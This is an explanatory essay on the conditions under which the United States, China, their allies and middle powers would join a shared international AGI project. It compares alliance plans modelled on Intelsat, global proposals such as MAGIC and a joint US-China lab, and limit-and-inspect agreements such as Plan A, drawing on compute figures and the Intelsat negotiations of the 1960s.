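# Why leading and lagging states would or would not join a shared international AI project

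## What a shared AI project is and when a state would join one

A shared AI project is an organisation through which several governments jointly fund and oversee the development of advanced AI and use the resulting systems. Private companies now do this development, and the leading ones are American. Under a shared project, a group of states would oversee those companies or replace them.

Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, sets a high bar by requiring that the system do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The note counts a project as international only if the governments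 of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee it. A company with foreign investors would not qualify, nor would a national laboratory that hosts visiting scientists.

A shared AI project differs from a treaty to limit AI, which restrains its members but doesn't build anything. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies agreements under which states cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A shared project also differs from an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear programmes that states run themselves but builds none of its own. Joint projects and limits on AI can overlap, though, because several proposals for a joint project include a promise to stop the most advanced training outside it.

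### Types of proposal

The proposals differ in which states are members and in whether the members ban frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) outside the project.

A research laboratory admits any state willing to pay, works on science or safety, and leaves governments and companies free to build what they like elsewhere. An alliance project brings together the leading state and its allies, with the leader in control, and usually requires members to give up their own frontier training. Forethought's plan, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, is an example. A global monopoly also includes rivals, especially China, and is the only place where anyone may build the most advanced systems, as in the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). A middle-power pool excludes both the United States and China. Its members are mid-sized economies with significant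 AI talent or resources but no frontier programme, and they pool these to build competitive models without restricting anyone else.

Without the ban, a state can join, pay its fee and keep its own programme running in case the project disappoints. The ban would remove that fallback and leave the state reliant on a single organisation for its whole position in AI. Supporters still want it, because a developer with no close competitor can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Forethought lists at least a short monopoly second among its aims, after political feasibility. One paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a partial ban that would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, in particular the ability to do AI research, while the project promotes helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers could separate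 the two kinds technically.

Many of these ideas are called "CERN for AI", which obscures their differences. People have used the label for a public counterweight to the big companies, an institute that tests models for safety, a European computing scheme and a joint effort to build frontier models. A government could join a testing institute and still refuse to merge its frontier programme with anyone else's.

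CERN is only a loose model for a shared AI project. European governments founded it in 1954 as a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members, who pay roughly in line with national income, share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. But CERN does basic science, publishes its results, and produces little that has commercial or military use. Forethought's series argues that neither of the usual historical models, CERN and the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), fits well, because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. It would also have military uses. A state that shares AI therefore gives its partners something they could use to compete with it, a risk that CERN's founders had little reason to worry about.

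### When a state would join

Nobody can order a state into such a project, so a state joins only if membership is worth at least as much to it as staying out. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it stays out. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that every needed member prefers to its outside option, and it may be empty.

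Suppose two bakers on the same street are thinking of merging. Alone, Anna earns 60,000 euros a year and Ben earns 30,000. By sharing a shop, an oven and the rent, they would earn 100,000 together. Neither will accept less than they earn alone, so both would accept any split that gives Anna between 60,000 and 70,000 and Ben the rest. That range is their zone of agreement. If the merged shop would earn only 85,000, they would have no zone of agreement, because no split could give both of them at least what they earn alone.

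Expectations can also close the zone, even if nothing about the merged shop changes. Suppose Anna expects to take most of Ben's customers next year and earn 80,000 alone, while Ben expects to keep earning his 30,000. They can't both be right, but together they expect 110,000 from staying apart, which is more than the merged shop could pay, so they don't merge.

States are in the same position but have far worse information. The realistic alternatives Forethought considers for the United States include a government project of its own and regulated private development, both of which would keep it in the lead. A rival great power such as China can continue its own programme. Middle powers have weaker alternatives. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes their choice as between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or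 Chinese systems, the supplier can read their data, impose worse terms or cut them off. If they hold back, their economies and armed forces fall behind those of states that adopt AI.

A joint project has to offer every member more than it could get outside the project, and leading and lagging states want opposite things from it. The leader gives up an advantage by sharing knowledge that others lack and letting them vote on how to use it. The laggard accepts a lower rank in writing, and under a ban it also gives up the chance of overtaking the leader. Terms that make joining more attractive to one side tend to make it less attractive to the other. For example, wide access to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) would please the laggards but alarm the leader. Guaranteeing the leader a majority of votes would please the leader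 but alarm the laggards.

The extra value that pooling creates, like the 10,000 euros that the bakers gain by merging, could be used to win every state's consent. Some of it would come from shared costs. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it afterwards, and Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Some might come from safety, if a joint project made loss of control less likely. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. But the bakery example is too optimistic in one respect, because first place, unlike the bakers' money, cannot be divided between two governments. A government that cares mainly about being ahead of the other gains little from a larger total.

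The founders can also change what states get if they stay out. Under Forethought's plan, states outside the project would still receive benefits if they stopped frontier training, but would lose AI-related trade if they continued. The threat of losing trade makes refusal less attractive without making membership better, and it only works if the founders control something the other states need.

How much a state needs in order to join depends first on whether it leads or lags, and by how much. Finke argues that the incentives of states that sign an agreement to limit AI may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state, and on how strongly governments believe in the risks and benefits of AI. The same applies to a joint project, where the leader would hand over more.

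### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, China is second, and all other states are far behind both, though how far depends on the measure.

One measure is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75 percent of the world total, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The US and Chinese figures come from a count of large computing clusters operating in May 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October and November 2026, has newer figures based on customs records. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two sources use different methods, so the lower figure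 for China does not prove that its share has fallen.

Recent chip flows favour the United States even more. Using the same Epoch data, 何 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of those chips are weaker models. Chinese production also looks unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

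These counts probably understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, because Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025, but the range runs from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s.

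The middle powers hold only a small share of the world's compute. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that, in the same unit, the United States had 1,079,000 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe will still hold only around 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031. Most of the world's compute belongs to companies rather than states. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025.

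The other common measure is how many months pass before a Chinese model matches the best American one. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Finke's assumption of a seven-month gap comes from this estimate, which uses data up to December 2025.

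More recent estimates are similar, although they are individuals' judgements. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. One sign of a smaller gap is Epoch AI's finding that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models.

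Some sources report almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put the difference at around 3 percent.

A gap of a few percent between models can also be a gap of several months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scored 154, or some 6 percent more. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, so the Chinese model was still behind the level an American model had reached more than seven months earlier. This explains only part of the disagreement, since Stanford also reports that the two countries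 have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which never happened on Epoch AI's index. Months are the more useful unit for a government deciding whether to pool, because they measure how long the leader would have a capability to itself.

Even so, measuring the American lead in months may leave out most of the advantage. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real US advantage over China is having about nine times the compute (Wang estimates roughly seven). As AI does more of the work of AI research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and can deploy more AI workers in its economy or armed forces. On that view, a six-month lead today could grow without any new American discovery. If both governments believed this, the US would demand better terms for joining than model scores alone suggest, and China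 would have reason to settle early.

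## The case for an alliance project that the leader controls

The leading state has the most to give up in a shared project, so some proposals leave it in charge. The United States would build AGI with a small group of allies, own more than half of the project and hold most of the votes. The allies would contribute money, researchers and their chip industries, and promise not to build a rival. In return, they would get a share of something they could not build alone. Forethought admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's people. It defends the idea because the United States is unlikely to accept less control, and because other countries would have even less say if it built AGI alone.

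### An Intelsat for AGI

The plan that Forethought published in January 2026, with a draft treaty, has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are founders because the makers of advanced chips depend on their companies. Taiwan is not a founder, although its company TSMC manufactures the most advanced AI chips. Forethought hopes that leaving Taiwan out will make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse.

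Members pay into the project and receive equity, which brings a share of the profits and, for countries, votes.

| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half goes equally to each country, half by population |
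| Later buyers | 23% | On sale in stages; companies may buy but get no votes |

On average, each of the eight allies would hold less than 2 percent of the votes. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its design and when to release it. These need two thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the plan, the consent of two thirds of the founders.

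Under the draft treaty, members give up independent frontier training. To train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs), a member needs the project's permission and must let inspectors check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could adjust this threshold as the technology changes.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to secure a long lead. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would use kill switches and divided model weights to stop the United States from seizing everything.

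A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither attacked a member nor trained above the line without permission. It can then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It also receives a small part of the 10 percent. If every country qualified, China, with a sixth of the world's people, would get less than 1 percent of the equity for staying out of the race.

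### A partnership without votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an alliance project that would leave the United States with even more control. Its model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, through which the United States and several allies developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and firms in the partner countries take subcontracts. Each country joins at one of three tiers, which reflect how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

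The AI version would bring together the US government, allied democracies (including Taiwan) and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. It would start with a pilot of one cluster and one frontier training run. If the pilot worked, the partners would invest more and might later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Members could therefore keep their own programmes until they had seen the joint one succeed.

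Belfield expects allies to have no formal votes, because voting could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would inform and consult them, then decide. Allies could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for partners without votes. The United Kingdom and Canada contributed research and scientists, but Belfield notes that they had no part in its decisions. After the war, the United States denied them access to the bomb.

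Belfield compares this partnership on seven properties with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks the partnership best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but behind a national project on security and behind both alternatives on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

### What the United States would gain

Forethought lists cost-sharing first among the American incentives, but the saving is doubtful. The United States would pay at least 52 percent of the cost. If the project made training runs three times as large, the American share would be more than one and a half times the full cost of an ordinary run, which private companies would have paid for anyway. The extra spending would go toward lengthening the American lead.

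The allies' money would matter more if costs grew beyond what companies can raise. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Belfield thinks clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and argues that several governments could borrow such sums more easily than one. But American companies would hardly need foreign help to pay what Abecassis and colleagues project the leading cluster will cost in 2028.

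An alliance project might recruit researchers more easily than a national one. Forethought suggests that foreign scientists may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States alone would control it, and that the best American researchers might accept strict security more readily in an international project than in a national one. It gives no evidence for either claim. Belfield expects security measures such as intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless rooms to make it harder for any such project to recruit and keep staff.

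Chip supply is a better reason, because the United States cannot quickly replace its foreign suppliers. TSMC makes the chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. An alliance could give American buyers priority, persuade both companies to expand, and stop sales to countries that defied the training ban. The gain would be more secure access to chips and a more complete cutoff of rivals, since the United States already has most of the world's AI compute and hardly needs an alliance to get chips today.

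A joint project's legitimacy may also be valuable to the United States. Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project, since an American president would have to persuade allies and companies in secret before launching one. Forethought adds that foreign members would check the power of any one government. American citizens might welcome that check, but it would also limit the administration that signed the treaty.

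The strength of these reasons depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect something as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is the most important reason. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they would give up much more for a secure lead. Forethought thinks that expecting an intelligence explosion would make an international project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first view or something close to it.

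### Whether allies could force their way in

If these gains did not persuade the United States, its allies could try threats. Forethought lists several:

- withholding chips or the machines that make them, or selling them to China
- banning their citizens from American AI projects
- closing their markets to American AI
- building a rival programme
- in the extreme, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war

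Forethought concedes that many of these are far from anything likely today.

The strongest threat is to withhold chipmaking machines, but it would work slowly. The Dutch government could stop ASML's exports, and no other supplier could fill the gap. This would limit future chip production, but American companies could keep using the chips they already own. It would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which are both friendly to the Netherlands. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do more damage together, but Belfield points out that they rely on the United States for their defence against China. He doubts that they could defend themselves without it, or that Britain or France would protect them instead. If the three sold to China, they would be arming a state they fear.

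Allied governments could more easily restrict access to their markets, which they already control. But their own companies would then lose access to the best models, so a partial restriction is more believable than a complete one. A ban on working for American projects would be hard to enforce against researchers who can emigrate, and many allied researchers already work in the United States.

Belfield describes a rival project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have formed the project's core. On today's figures this is a weak threat, because the six other G7 members together have less than a tenth as many advanced chips as the United States and would have to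 buy most of the chips they lack from Nvidia, an American company. Belfield calls the rival project very much a second-best option. It is useful to the allies because it would tie up resources and slow the Americans relative to China.

Countries that depend on American protection cannot credibly threaten the United States with military action. So in late 2026, the allies can make an American solo project slower and more expensive, but they probably cannot stop it. Forethought replies that governments that believed AGI was near might take risks that look absurd now, because they would fear losing all their power. It also argues that a weak threat might be enough, since the plan requires so little of the United States.

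### Why the United States shared Intelsat

The United States has previously shared a technology it dominated. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States set up the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, in the 1960s. After the Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a quick success in response, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries.

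No ally forced this decision, since the US government made it before consulting any of them and could have paid for and built the satellites alone. It shared because it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and a system that looked American would have been poor propaganda. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the telephone company, whose planned satellites needed costly ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. It needed some consent from other governments in any case, because they had to permit ground stations on their territory, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

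European governments wanted access to the technology and a say in running the system. They considered threatening to build their own but realised they lacked the means. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) agreed, estimating that Europe was several years from launching any communications satellite on its own rockets and many years from a competing system. It warned that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

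Europe improved its position by negotiating as a bloc. COMSAT preferred to negotiate with each country separately, but in March 1964 the State Department's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that this might be impossible. Chayes had heard that the British and French agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe. Forethought's AGI plan copies this step by having a few democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington.

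The Soviet Union stayed out. At a meeting with Chayes and other American officials in Geneva in June 1964, a Soviet delegation objected that the American majority was based on telephone traffic and took little account of television. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. The Soviet absence did little harm, because most of the country's long-distance communications were domestic and Intersputnik, the rival system it launched in 1971, remained small. China has much more reason to compete in AI than the Soviet Union had to compete in satellite communications.

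### The terms of 1964 and 1973

The interim agreement of August 1964 gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0 percent. The higher figure also fits the treaty's rules, under which new members could receive at most 17 percent of the votes and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of 61.0, or about 50.6 percent, which is close to the floor of 50.5 percent that Forethought reports. If the share had started at 60.1 percent, it could have fallen to 49.9 percent, and the United States would have lost its majority.

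The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. On fourteen important matters, including satellite types, budgets and contracts, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If sixty days passed without agreement, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent for several of these matters, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

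For their money, the allies received satellite service, part ownership and a return on their investment. Their companies could also win contracts roughly in proportion to each country's share, if their bids matched others on price, quality and timing. Under the UK Foreign Office text, members could use inventions from the joint contracts royalty-free only to build equipment for Intelsat itself, and the rule excluded anything to do with rockets. This is narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical data that Forethought describes. The United States shared its satellite technology but kept its launch technology, which its allies would have needed to compete.

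The system produced results quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the agreement, and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

The United States had gained its early control by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, was much less favourable to it. According to Forethought, the agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the United States used the system. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives counted the end of the American veto among the main changes. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff after a six-year transition. Members also won recognition for regional satellite systems, although the United States had wanted Intelsat to remain the only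 system.

This exchange suited the United States because the decisions it cared about most, especially the type of satellite, came early, and because everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if it expected its dominance to grow. Parrack's argument about compute gives it reason to expect that. Forethought's draft treaty could delay permanent terms until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, and the allies would worry that the United States might no longer need them by then.

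### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

The stakes are much higher with AGI than with satellite communications, and Forethought argues that this would help the leader attract allies. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion. If AGI created far more wealth than that, even a small share might satisfy an ally that disliked the other terms. This argument is plausible for money but less so for security, because a government that fears domination will care more about control as the technology becomes more powerful.

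Military use nearly caused trouble for Intelsat as well. In early 1964 the Pentagon wanted half of a shared satellite system for military use, and Chayes reported that Sweden and Austria had flatly refused to join on those terms. The armed forces eventually set up separate satellites. The permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), allowed Intelsat to offer specialised services only for non-military purposes. Separating military from civilian use would be much harder with AGI, since the same model could help a company with its accounts and an army with its cyberattacks.

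Forethought replies that membership could stay small, perhaps only the Five Eyes, or that an inner group could have full access to the technology while other members get a limited version. AI might also help monitor whether members misuse shared models. But the Five Eyes include neither the Netherlands nor any of the East Asian chipmakers, so a project kept small enough for members to trust each other would lose most of the chip supply that gives the United States its best reason to join.

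Secrecy is the remaining difficulty. American arms-export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellites, and AI weights would be a far more valuable target for spies. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies. He would put the project's clusters on American soil and have the US national security community guard them. This would protect the technology from outsiders but leave the allies with no physical control over what they have paid for. Forethought's plan would give them some control by putting half of the computing power abroad, but the project would then have to defend more sites in more countries.

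## The case for one global project that includes rivals

An alliance project would exclude China, which would keep racing. Under Forethought's plan, the alliance would try to win that race by a wide enough margin that it can take the time to be careful. Other authors think the race itself is the danger, and that it will end only if the United States and China build advanced AI in the same project.

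*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary published by the research institute LawAI, gives two reasons for such a lab. Each side in a race has an incentive to spend less on safety, for fear of falling behind. A country that does fall behind in a contest for decisive military technology may also attack the leader while it still can. If the commentary is right about the second danger, a long American lead would give China more cause to strike first.

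### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the plan that later authors cite as the origin of the idea of one global project. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every member would outlaw training runs outside MAGIC that used more than a set amount of computing power. Cloud-computing companies would block such runs, and members would check each other's enforcement. Countries that refused to join or broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The limit would fall over time because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the plan, points out that MAGIC's researchers could work without a race because everyone else would be under the limit.

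MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest of 2023, and look for designs they could prove safe, rather than try to build the most powerful AI as soon as possible. They would move to more capable systems only after proving a design safe, and would stop if the proof failed. They would work in a neutral location, on computers with no connection to the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

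The paper suggests that the United States and China could champion the project, but recommends an early promise that every country may join. It predicts that this promise would attract states that would otherwise have no influence over AI. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more member. Later, members would share the profits from more general systems. The paper calls for an equitable division of these benefits but gives no formula for it and no voting rule.

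They admit that a large membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they propose including many countries in the moratorium but few in the most advanced research. They think states would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. But a state outside the inner group would give up its own frontier programme and receive the project's results without the knowledge behind them. China might reject that role, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

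Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They only sketch a possible path, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development impose national moratoria that then become the basis for a treaty. The leading state might therefore have to stop before its rivals had promised anything. None of the precedents they cite involved rival powers building a decisive technology together. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Manhattan Project kept its work secret, and the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property helped poorer countries obtain medicines.

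### OpenSeek

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint project of the United States and China alone. The two governments would merge one leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that might be called OpenSeek.

Countries that give up nuclear weapons can spend the money on housing or health care, but countries that give up advanced AI would also lose its civilian uses, which Goldstein and Salib expect to be even more important than the military ones. They therefore consider AI disarmament a nonstarter. But AI is easier to share than a missile, because a model is computer code that the leader can copy for the laggard almost for free. A promise to share would not be enough, since either government could hand over a weak model and keep a better one secret. If the two governments jointly own the best laboratory in the world, each knows that it has the best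 model.

To keep OpenSeek ahead, both governments would put their AI investments into it until it had the most computing power in the world, and it would offer researchers the highest pay. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because otherwise one might be able to run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

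This equal split would require a large sacrifice from the United States, which on Epoch AI's figures has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the chips that run models are distributed in the same way, the United States would have to hand over more than two fifths of its own or wait while China built more. The leader would also lose more by sharing the model than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because sharing it ends the lead, even though the copy is free.

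The OpenSeek plan also does not ban other laboratories. Either government could take everything OpenSeek produced and improve on it in a secret project, and even a small improvement might put that government ahead. Goldstein and Salib rely on OpenSeek's money and talent to prevent this. MAGIC addresses the problem more directly through its moratorium, but the moratorium requires far more inspection.

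### Why joint ownership is harder than splitting a prize

The owners of a joint project also have to decide whose interests its AI will serve. OpenSeek's two national versions avoid part of this problem, because each government would direct its own. A single powerful system that acted for both governments would have to weigh their interests against each other.

The obvious solution is to fix the weights in advance, for example at half each, but a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this only when the owners have the same beliefs about the world. He showed that, for such owners, any Pareto-optimal arrangement (one where no change could make one owner better off without making another worse off) amounts to maximising a fixed, weighted sum of their interests. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that this no longer holds when the owners' beliefs differ.

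In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this rule before they see the cake.

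No robot with fixed weights can follow that rule, because it would give Alice the whole cake only if her interests had more than two thirds of the weight, and it would then do so whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell show that the robot must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour.

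Suppose the American government expects larger computing clusters to bring most of the progress in AI, while the Chinese government expects better algorithms to do so. By the same logic, both would at first prefer a jointly owned AI that later favours whichever government was right. The other government would then have strong reason to break the agreement, because a very powerful system would increasingly serve its rival. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the owners remain willing to uphold them after learning whose predictions were right. They also assume that each owner knows what the other believes, which would be difficult for rival governments.

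The result is partly encouraging, because disagreement made the joint robot worth more to both owners (27 instead of 20). In principle, a bet could also help the two bakers who could not merge because Anna expected to take most of Ben's customers and he did not believe her. But if they merged, nobody would find out who was right, so the bet could not be settled. A joint AI project would likewise prevent the two governments from learning who would have won the race, which may be what they disagree about most.

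### Limits and inspection instead of joint building

Others want rivals to agree on limits and inspect each other, but not to build anything together. They often call for an "IAEA for AI" in place of a "CERN for AI". Advocates of this approach argued in 2026 that any joint laboratory governments could realistically found at the time would start well behind the companies and slow nobody down. In their view, a laboratory that absorbed all the leading companies would make AI safer, but it would be far harder to set up than an inspectorate. They also believe that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines first, then create an inspectorate to check compliance.

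The two approaches can be combined. Belfield would have an international agency certify each country's AI regulation and deny advanced chips to countries that failed, while the United States and its allies carried out the frontier training. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has spoken in favour of both. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he told an audience at Davos in January that he had always dreamed of a scientific collaboration as AGI came close. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that in July he called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks.

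*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the stricter proposals for limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, though people could keep using today's AI. Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament applies to this proposal, because members would give up most of the benefits of better systems for as long as the ban lasted.

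The most detailed proposal, Plan A, slows AI down without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and takes the form of a story about the years to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived.

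The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each side keeps all its new and traced chips in data centres that the other may audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to train models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use the systems they have to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive.

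Under Plan A, every government would police the companies on its own soil and could check on the others, Kokotajlo explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The plan creates no global developer or regulator. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and other companies and countries could catch up. Plan A would therefore give China much of the knowledge it would get from OpenSeek. The United States would keep its companies, but Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is sympathetic to the plan, concedes that the country would give up a huge part of its lead.

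Kokotajlo's group also worries about what happens if the agreement fails. The world would have kept building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to holding back a fire while filling the city with wood. The group proposes putting new data centres where the other side can destroy them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either country could then cripple the other's AI, but it would lose its own as a result.

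### Whether verification can produce a deal

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A solves the wrong problem. Inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to accept the rule. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection makes promises more believable, but it cannot produce an agreement if every division of the benefits fails one side's participation constraint.

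In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports such a body and thinks that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. But he observes that almost nobody doubted the nuclear inspectors' main conclusions about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. The governments agreed on most of the facts but still had opposing interests.

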